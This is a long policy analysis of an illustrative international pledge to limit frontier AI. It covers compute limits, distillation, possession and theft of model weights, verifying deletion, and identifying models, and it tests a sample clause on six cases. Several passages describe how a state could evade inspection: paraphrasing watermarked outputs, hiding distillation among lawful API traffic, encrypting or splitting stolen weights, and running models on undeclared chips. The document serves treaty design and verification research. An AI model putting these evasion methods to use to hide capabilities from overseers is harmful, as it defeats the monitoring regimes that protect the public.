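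A pledging state would also be harder to catch than the Chinese companies in one respect. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so any traffic from there was suspicious. A state that joined the regime in exchange for API access would be a lawful customer, with ministries, hospitals and schools sending millions of requests, and it could hide its distillation among their requests without using false accounts. The treaty could require providers to verify large customers' identities and report their total usage to the treaty body, though the state would want guarantees that nobody reads its patients' questions.

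The security agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful for training. This may be acceptable against an anonymous reseller, but it would be serious against a treaty partner, because a false alarm could lead to a hospital unknowingly receiving deliberately worse answers.

### What the student can show

Inspectors at a declared site can ask to see the training data. If providers gave them cryptographic fingerprints of the answers sent to the country, the inspectors could search the data for exact matches without reading either side's text in full. But changing one word changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss translated answers, and the researchers in Shanghai translated many of their examples as a normal part of preparing them.

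A provider can also watermark its answers by making the model favour certain tokens in a pattern that readers don't notice. The 2024 Meta paper *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* showed that a student model trained on such answers can pick up traces of the pattern. In some tests, the traces were detectable with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked. A state that expected an inspection would presumably paraphrase the answers before training, which weakens the signal.

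Without a mark, inspectors would have to rely on resemblance. A student may copy its teacher's common phrases, make the same unusual mistakes, or give the teacher's name when asked what it is. But a model can also pick up these traits from AI text on the web. If 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token collection came from chatbots, the student would have trained on 150 billion tokens of their writing by accident, almost twenty times as much as in the distillation example above. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, it denied deliberately including text from OpenAI's models in V3's pre-training data, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers from them. Inspectors can use resemblance to decide which training records to ask for, but a state could always attribute the resemblance to web data.

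A state that uses an open-weight teacher leaves no usage record with any provider, because it runs the model on its own chips. It can also read the full output probabilities and generate as much data as it wants. The security agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Generating the data also takes too few chips for a search to find. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for R1, and nobody would have to declare them under the draft by Scher and colleagues. At a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, they could generate all 8 billion tokens in the example in four or five days. Inspectors could then find the distillation only where the state trains the student, by checking the source of each part of the student's training data.

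## Limits on possessing frontier weights

A state can keep every promise about training, fine-tuning and distillation and still hold a frontier model by copying weights that someone else trained. A foreign developer may publish the weights, or a thief may take them. A pledge meant to prevent a state from having frontier models therefore also needs a clause about holding weights.

### What each verb covers

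A pledge not to "receive" weights suggests a willing giver, so a spy agency that copied them from a company's servers could argue that nobody had given it anything. "Acquire" covers theft and downloads as well as gifts, but not copies obtained before the pledge took effect, such as a model a university downloaded the day before. "Possess" covers those older copies too, much as "retain" covers existing weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention. "Run" covers using a model on chips in the country, and "transfer" covers passing the weights to someone else.

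Suppose a state promises, for itself and everyone in its territory, not to do one of these things. The table shows what each promise would forbid.

| Case | Receive | Acquire | Possess | Run | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agency steals a company's weights and stores them | Arguable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| University keeps an old download on a shelf | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
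| Local website downloads a published model and offers copies | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Foreign company runs its own model in a local data centre | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ministry queries a model abroad through an API | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |

Only a ban on possessing the weights covers both spy agencies and universities. But such a ban leaves unclear whether a foreign company may run its model in a data centre inside the country, which many states will want because it keeps patient records there. The pledge could permit this if only the supplier holds the keys that decrypt the weights, so that local staff can maintain the machines without being able to copy the model.

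### Two definitions of forbidden weights

Miotti's treaty draft explicitly bans possession. Each party would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many published models exceed that limit if the parties count FLOP in the usual way rather than by Miotti's 32-bit definition. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a banned model could run on one workstation.

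Miotti would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year, and expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. A researcher could therefore download a legal model and find it illegal two years later. The draft's article on revisions has no rule for copies that people already hold. A possession clause would need one, such as a one-year grace period for deleting them.

The US export rule of January 2025 did not restrict published models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued it, described the controlled weights as those of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". In practice this meant closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced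 published one, so the threshold could rise when a more advanced model was published. The bureau has since rescinded the rule, though Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the bureau did not specifically address the control on weights.

Most of this definition would suit a pledge poorly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If so, the definition would exclude them. The rising threshold is a worse problem. If a company published a poorly made model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a pledging state could lawfully hold a stolen closed model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even if the stolen model were far more capable. A better definition would cover every unpublished model above a certain score on a capability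 index.

The distinction between published and unpublished weights is still worth keeping because it affects what inspectors can conclude from finding a copy. A ministry has no innocent explanation for having an unpublished model on its server if the owner never licensed it, but it may have simply downloaded a published model, as anyone can.

### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers the files and the commands for running them. The file is about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*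 (2026). The 4-bit version would take about three hours to download at one gigabit per second.

How close this brings a state to the frontier depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

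Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares the hacking ability of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with that of earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't easily train on private questions, so the public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

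All these lags are shorter than a year. A state that had promised to stay two years behind the leaders could get within a few months of them by downloading one model, and limits on the state's own training would not apply to that model.

A state could hardly comply with a literal ban on possessing such a model. Students, companies and hobbyists can all download the file, and Özcan and colleagues write that published weights have "no undo button". A state that guaranteed that nobody in its territory had a copy would be in breach almost at once. Miotti's wording is more careful, because each party "undertakes to prohibit" possession. A state could keep that promise by passing a law and enforcing it reasonably well, even if some copies remained, as pirated films do in states that ban them. But a government could also pass the law and then make little effort to enforce it, particularly against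 its own army.

Scher and colleagues, who would not restrict the use of published models, warn that their approach depends on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would also need more invasive measures to control inference. A pledging state can't prevent this alone, since it has no say over what Moonshot or Amazon publishes. The United States doesn't seem about to stop such releases either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

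### A list, a date or a ban on hosting

The parties could draw up a list of models that nobody in a pledging state may hold. A list would be clear to everyone, and inspectors could compare the cryptographic fingerprints of files they find with those of the published files. But the list would be out of date much of the time. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. A committee that met every three months to update the list would usually find that people had downloaded each new model weeks earlier.

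A list would also have to cover altered versions, whose fingerprints differ from the original's. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The company took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. If the main distributor can't or won't keep track of such copies, a small country's regulator would probably do no better.

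A cut-off date avoids disputes over individual models. If the date were 5 December 2026, the state could keep K3.1 Pro and Ergo indefinitely but could not adopt any model published later. The treaty body would record the fingerprints of all notable models published by then, so that nobody could backdate a newer file. The rule would be lenient at first, because the state could have a model about three months behind the frontier, but it would get stricter every year. It would also stop hospitals from using a small, harmless model published in 2030, so it should apply only to models above a modest capability score.

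The cutoff date could also move. A rule that allowed only weights published at least two years earlier would keep the state a steady distance behind the frontier. In December 2026, it would still exclude DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, but it would allow the model a few weeks later. The capability of permitted models would rise with the frontier, as it does under any relative limit.

A ban on hosting at scale would restrict only large services, not downloads. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter soon after Moonshot published it. Developers already set limits on large services in their licences. K3's licence requires a company that sells models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. A treaty would need to set its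 limit in tokens or chips rather than revenue, because a ministry may run a huge service without earning anything.

Such a ban would be fairly easy to check, but it has little to do with what most parties fear. Hospitals and schools would lose their service, but the ban would not affect a weapons laboratory that needs a model for only a few dozen people. The ban makes sense only if the other parties mainly want to stop the state's companies from competing with theirs, and in that case few states would sign.

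Of these options, a cut-off date is the best for a pledge. The state should guarantee compliance by its own agencies and by companies with large clusters. For everyone else, it should promise only a reasonable effort, because nobody could police what a student keeps on a laptop.

### Stolen weights

A pledge can be stricter about unpublished weights. The state could promise not to solicit a theft, which would cover paying hackers, recruiting an employee or hinting to a friendly gang that it would buy. It could also promise not to accept stolen weights from anyone, including an ally. If a copy turned up in its territory, the state would have to tell the treaty body within a few days and share what it knew about how the copy got there.

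The usual duty to return stolen property helps very little with stolen weights, because the owner still has the original and a thief who hands back a drive may have kept other copies. The state should instead have to destroy every copy it can find, under observation, after the owner has had a chance to identify the model. It should also hand over the logs, since they may show who else received the model.

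Under Miotti's draft, parties would report anyone they suspected of developing or using highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, and would report suspected breaches of the treaty. But a gang that had stolen a model and was still looking for a buyer would be neither developing nor using it, so a pledge should mention stolen weights explicitly.

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people who had them legitimately. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Espionage cases have mostly concerned other secrets. An American jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets to benefit China,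 but the files he took described Google's chips and data-centre software. The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 accused Chinese companies of distillation, which doesn't require the original model's weights.

The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that states aren't stealing weights, because a company whose file has been copied still has the file and may never notice. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways of attacking them, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and judges that companies are far from able to stop the most capable states. One practical defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. At ten megabits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice the theft.

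How the pledge assigns responsibility matters when a private person holds a stolen copy of the weights. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions. It isn't automatically responsible for a criminal gang, but it can breach a duty to prevent or punish what the gang does. Miotti's draft makes each party responsible for regulating "artificial intelligence developers" under its jurisdiction, which leaves out a gang or data broker that has never developed AI. "Any person or entity within its jurisdiction" would be safer wording. The pledge should also treat the state as the holder from the moment one of its agencies confiscates the copy and keeps it. Otherwise, a state could acquire a frontier model through a police raid.

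### Looking for one terabyte

A trillion weights take up one terabyte at 8 bits each, and ordinary drives hold many times that. The owner can encrypt the file so that it looks like random data, or split it across several drives in different buildings. Even if inspectors find nothing on the machines a state shows them, they cannot prove that no copy exists. A ban on possession is therefore not verifiable by the standard used for other clauses.

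Running the model is harder to hide than storing it, because the chips normally hold all the weights in their own fast memory. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. The table compares that capacity with three published models.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | Fits in 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
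| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | Yes |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | Yes, at either size |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Just too large |

A cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody has to declare, could hold Ergo at 8 bits per parameter and have 180 gigabytes of memory left for the text being processed. Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters per token, so the cluster could produce about 1.2 billion tokens a day at a tenth of its peak 16-bit speed. That is enough for 1,200 analysts to use a million tokens each per day.

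The limit excludes K3.1 Pro in its 4-bit form, but only by 120 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to 3 bits would reduce them to about 1,050 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The state could also run the model without AI chips. A server with three terabytes of ordinary memory could hold the 8-bit version, and if it read that memory at 500 gigabytes a second, it would produce almost five tokens a second. That is far too slow for a public service, but a small team with a few important questions could leave it running overnight.

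Lowering the limit to eight H100s wouldn't help much. Together they have 640 gigabytes of memory, so Ergo would still fit at 4 bits. A limit low enough to exclude all such models would apply to single servers in universities and small companies.

Large services are much easier to notice. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens of Ergo a day, the state would need about 1,300 H100s at the same speed. Satellites can miss a site of that size, as the search for hidden data centres shows, but the state couldn't keep a service with ten million users secret. Inspectors could open an account, and the service would also have procurement records, a support desk and probably advertisements. A medium-sized service inside an army or intelligence agency would be harder to detect, because its thousands of users would all have signed secrecy agreements.

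A ban on possessing closed weights may be worth having even if inspectors can't verify it. If a defector brought out proof that the defence ministry held a stolen model, the other parties could cut off chips and API access at once, without having to show that the ministry had trained anything. Without the ban, holding the model would be embarrassing but possibly lawful. The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who use the model, so the ban discourages wide use more than quiet storage.

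### Proving deletion and identifying a model

Computer scientists can prove that a device no longer holds a file. Perito and Tsudik published a method in 2010 in which the inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data, then asks for a checksum that the device can calculate only if it still holds all of that data. A correct checksum shows that nothing else survived, provided the device couldn't use memory elsewhere during the test. The method was meant for small embedded devices. It would take hours or days on a data centre's drives, and it wouldn't show whether someone had copied the file beforehand.

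That gap seems fundamental for ordinary computers, because a perfect copy leaves no trace in the original. In 2020, Broadbent and Islam showed that quantum encryption can certify that the recipient has deleted the encrypted data. The method works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so it doesn't apply to model weights on ordinary drives.

A supplier can keep more control over weights that it delivers itself. It can encrypt the file and release the key only to chips that decrypt the weights internally. If the state leaves the agreement, the supplier has the chips erase the key, which makes the encrypted file useless. This would ease O'Keefe's worry that a recipient might leave the regime and keep the weights. However, the chips would have to withstand tampering by a government that holds them for years, and researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection on hardware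 they could physically access. The method also does nothing to limit the use of published or stolen weights.

Identifying a running model is more promising. *LLMmap*, a 2024 paper by Pasquini and colleagues, compares a service's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. With eight questions, it told 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy. Another 2024 paper, *Model Equality Testing*, compares many sampled answers statistically, and found that 11 of 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models gave answers measurably different from those of the published weights. Inspectors could use such tests to check whether a state's "domestic" chatbot is really a foreign model, though heavy fine-tuning would make the match less certain.

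At declared sites, inspectors can also rerun some of the operator's work, a method that Scher and colleagues list for checking chips. The operator states which model it is using and logs its requests and answers. Inspectors then run that model on a sample of the requests and compare the answers. Small rounding differences are normal, but larger ones suggest that the operator used another model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adapts this method to detect the theft of weights, by looking for answers in which an attacker has hidden pieces of them. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check would have slowed such a theft more than 200-fold. It could protect a supplier's model in a pledging state's data centre, but inspectors could not apply it to a model that the state keeps on 16 chips in an undeclared office.

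## A combined pledge tested on six cases

A pledge has to combine several rules, because a state could get a frontier model by training one or by stealing the weights of an existing one, and a compute limit or a ban on stolen weights would each cover only one of these routes. The clause below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes that the parties have set up a treaty body and agreed on a capability index like Epoch AI's, on which the best models of late 2026 score about 165.

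> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. *Training.* The State shall not train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The total includes the compute behind any starting weights and synthetic data, but not the training of a teacher model.
> 2. *Post-training.* If the State starts from a model that a foreign developer has published, it may instead add up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This total includes all training since publication, whoever did it.
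> 3. *Distillation.* The State shall not train models on more than 100,000 answers, grades or tasks from any one family of listed models. Listed models are those that score above 140 on the agreed index.
> 4. *Weights.* The State shall not solicit, acquire or keep unpublished weights of a listed model without permission from the owner and the treaty body. It shall report any copy it finds within 72 hours and destroy it under observation.
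> 5. *Capability.* The State shall report any model it trains or modifies that scores above 140, and shall not use, copy or further train that model until the treaty body agrees. A published model that already scored above 140 counts only if it has gained more than three points.
> 6. *Exceptions.* Only the treaty body may permit exceptions, in advance and under its supervision.
> 7. *Scope.* "The State" means the government, everyone in its territory, and every company that has its headquarters or controlling owner there, wherever the company's chips are.

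The table applies each of the first five rules alone, and then the whole clause. "Frozen" means the state may train the model but not use it without permission.

| Case | Training | Post-training | Distillation | Weights | Capability | Whole clause | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and better algorithms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Frozen above 140 | Frozen above 140 | At a declared site |
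| Ministry fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on its own files with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Rarely |
| Company trains a student with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, using a million answers from a listed foreign model | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Frozen above 140 | Forbidden | Probably, if it used an API |
| Intelligence service stores stolen weights of a listed model without running them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Only through a leak |
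| Army runs 5,000 agents on an unmodified open-weight model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Perhaps |
| Hospitals train a medical model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden without an exception | Probably |

The training limit works poorly on its own. It stops the ministry and the hospitals, because training V3 already took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it doesn't stop the company or the intelligence service.

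Under the whole clause, the ministry uses only half its allowance. It could still break the rule by accident if it started from a version of V3 that somebody else had already retrained with 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, since the total would then be 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, but it can avoid this by starting from the original file. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the run would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the treaty's technical body would get supervised access to all the training data. A ministry that wanted to train on tax records might well give up the project.

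The intelligence service's case is legally simple, because the clause forbids the state to "retain" the weights, whether or not anyone runs them. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same verb in Article I, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* reprints.

### The laboratory's legal run

Suppose the laboratory trains its model three years after the state signs. If methods keep improving threefold a year, its 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP will achieve what takes about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at signing, more than six times what DeepSeek used for V3. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects algorithmic progress to be much harder to restrain than access to compute, because research is harder to monitor. Any compute that escapes a regime therefore achieves more over time,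 as does the compute that the regime allows.

The capability rule serves as a backup in this case. It doesn't make the training a breach, because the laboratory could not reliably have predicted the score, and a laboratory that expected punishment would have a reason to hide the result. The state breaks its promise only if it conceals the model or uses it without permission. But the laboratory still has the weights, and a government that later leaves the agreement can keep them.

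The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the technical body pause any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if saved versions of the model show worrying abilities. A pledge should include this power for runs close to the limit.

The laboratory's records also have to be accurate. Its declared total is only a fifth below the limit, so the 30 per cent error that the EU tolerates in estimates of training compute could put the true total over the limit.

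### The army's agents

The army's case is harder because the army trains no models. Suppose it runs its 5,000 agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion parameters per token, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second. Together the agents need about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, or about 530 H100s running at a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed. They could search foreign networks for weaknesses continuously, and every rule in the clause would allow it.

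Limits on processing speed would affect the army only slightly. Of the proposals whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten list, *A Narrow Path* would require a license for a cluster of this size, Aguirre's would not, and neither would ban it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the army would have to declare the cluster and accept monitoring, but could keep running existing models. Military sites might also get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, which Scher and colleagues concede other parties may find unfair.

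They also consider it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025, the difficulty of checking existing models seemed manageable to them, because those models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Open-weight models have improved a great deal in the sixteen months since.

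The army and the laboratory could also work together. At night, the agents could look for better training methods, which the laboratory would use in its next run of 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Neither would exceed a limit. The distillation rule would apply if the laboratory trained its model on the agents' output, but not if its staff read the agents' findings and changed their code. The capability rule would then be the only one left to stop the state from developing a much stronger model.

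The clause could include a cut-off date for open-weight models, but the army could still run as many agents as it liked on a model released before that date. Governments that fear such agents would do better to negotiate a separate limit on military use, measured in chips, than to argue that running a downloaded model is "development".

### An exception for the hospitals

The hospitals' run is twice the limit, so they need an exception like the one Scher and colleagues allow for medical technology. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose can also grant a presumption of approval to a whole class of such work for smaller projects, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

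Whether the hospitals deserve an exception depends on their training data. If they train the model only on scans and laboratory results, it will probably be useless for programming or planning. But a model that patients can talk to must be able to process ordinary language, and developers usually train that ability with a huge amount of general text. A run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on such text would produce a general model with medical knowledge. The treaty body could require the hospitals to keep the weights at a declared site until inspectors have tested the model on the general index, and to delete the weights if it scores above 140.

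The hospitals may not need a new model. The post-training rule would let them train a published model of V3's size on 450 billion tokens, which is probably more medical text than they have. The treaty body should therefore first ask why they can't use a published model.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting AI development, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks international bodies will find green-lighting especially hard, because they may not be able to judge a project without sharing algorithms and other secrets among their members. The hospitals probably have few AI secrets, but they do have patient records. Scher and colleagues propose logging the technical body's access to sensitive data and forbidding inspectors to take any storage device out of the building.

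Under the same draft, either the United States or China could veto the exception, so a state in a trade dispute with one of them might fear that its medical project would be blocked. The treaty body should have to decide within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and give its reasons in writing.

### Presumptions

If the hospitals start without permission, the draft by Scher and colleagues would presume that they were trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove their intent. The drawback is that the hospitals could then face the measures the draft permits against such a project: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

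Those measures must be necessary and proportionate, and an accused state gets five days to explain itself. But the draft provides no way to rebut the presumption, even for hospitals that began training a week too early.

A state outside the frontier could accept a milder version. A training run above the limit without permission would count as frontier development unless the state showed within 30 days that the model was narrow. This burden is fair because only the state has the records.

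The treaty also needs a presumption for missing records. Suppose the laboratory declares 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but three days of its logs are missing. In three days, 1,000 H100s could perform another 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, enough to take the run over the limit. If the treaty presumes that the chips were training the model during that time, the laboratory has a strong reason to keep its logs safe.

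### Who may change the limits

Training with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produces a better model every year, so the treaty body needs a way to lower the limit. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The technical body can also test models from legal training runs to measure how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce.

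Thirty days is more than enough time for the laboratory's whole run, which takes about nine days on 1,000 H100s. If the head of the technical body cut the limit to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP halfway through the run, the laboratory would already be over it. The text has to specify whether a run that was legal when it began may finish. If it may not, an emergency cut could end a project that the Council would have allowed a month later.

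Miotti's draft relies on slower, yearly reviews until the parties create an international agency to adjust the limits. The articles on reviews don't specify how many parties must agree to a change. Any state could also adopt stricter rules at home without waiting for the others.

### A duty that others can tighten

A government may well refuse to sign a promise that others can make stricter later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists preserving sovereignty among the things states will look for in such an agreement. Finke studies how to relax limits on AI rather than tighten them, but the concern is similar. If a council of experts judged the risks differently from the states, the states would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join. Finke also expects a state that has given up too much control to be more likely to break the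 agreement.

Yet states have accepted duties of this kind. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes. An amendment needs ratification and fails if even one member votes against it. A technical change that the Executive Council has recommended passes if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference decides.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further. Its members can vote for deeper cuts in chemicals it already covers. The text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, requires that members be told of a proposal six months before the meeting and make every effort to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough. The decision binds every member, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect after six months, according to the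 University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

At first, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured big economies. An amendment, published on the website of the UN's environment programme (UNEP), replaced this requirement with a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. Finke counts 197 ratifying states, none of which has used its right to withdraw.

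The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because rich countries that voted for deeper cuts had to make those cuts themselves, while under a non-development pledge the United States and China could lower a limit that doesn't apply to them. The draft by Scher and colleagues at least binds both countries to the same limits as everyone else, but it gives other states little say. Even a full amendment takes effect as soon as those two countries, the first members of the Executive Council, agree to it.

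A pledging state should therefore ask for a separate majority among the states that have made the pledge, and for a floor on the limit. The treaty body might be able to cut the limit by a factor of three each year, with six months' notice, but never below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP without the state's consent. Two such cuts would bring the limit to 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to the floor. After that, better algorithms would again allow more capable models under the same limit, and the other parties would have to rely on the capability rule. This is a real disadvantage for them, but few governments would sign without a floor.

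The right to leave also matters. Finke recommends four months' notice, mainly so that members could react if an outsider began to catch up. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the departing state would have to remove or disable all its large chip clusters during its twelve months' notice. Few hospitals or ministries could keep running their own models after that, so the right to leave would be worth little. As a compromise, a state that left because it had voted against a cut could keep enough chips to run its existing models, under continued monitoring.

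### A firm that rents chips abroad

Suppose a firm in the pledging state rents 2,000 H100s in another country and trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which takes about a month. The run uses five times the compute limit, but a pledge that covered only the state's territory would allow it. The illustrative clause forbids it because the firm has its headquarters in the pledging state.

The firm could complicate matters by hiring engineers in a third country. Scher and colleagues consider such an arrangement in their notes on restricted research. They want every state involved to answer for its own part, so their draft forbids parties to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting or supervising it, among other things. The draft's article on training has no such list. It covers only entities within a party's jurisdiction, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a foreign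 subsidiary. A pledge should explicitly cover subsidiaries and forbid the same kinds of help with training.

The pledging state would also need to find out about the run. Its inspectors have no right to enter a data centre abroad, so they depend on information from the company that rents out the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that only two of the eight proposals they compare would make such companies check who their customers are. Without those checks, the best evidence may be the firm's own accounts. A tax audit would be more likely than satellite imagery to reveal the run, which would cost about $2.8 million at $2 an hour for each chip.
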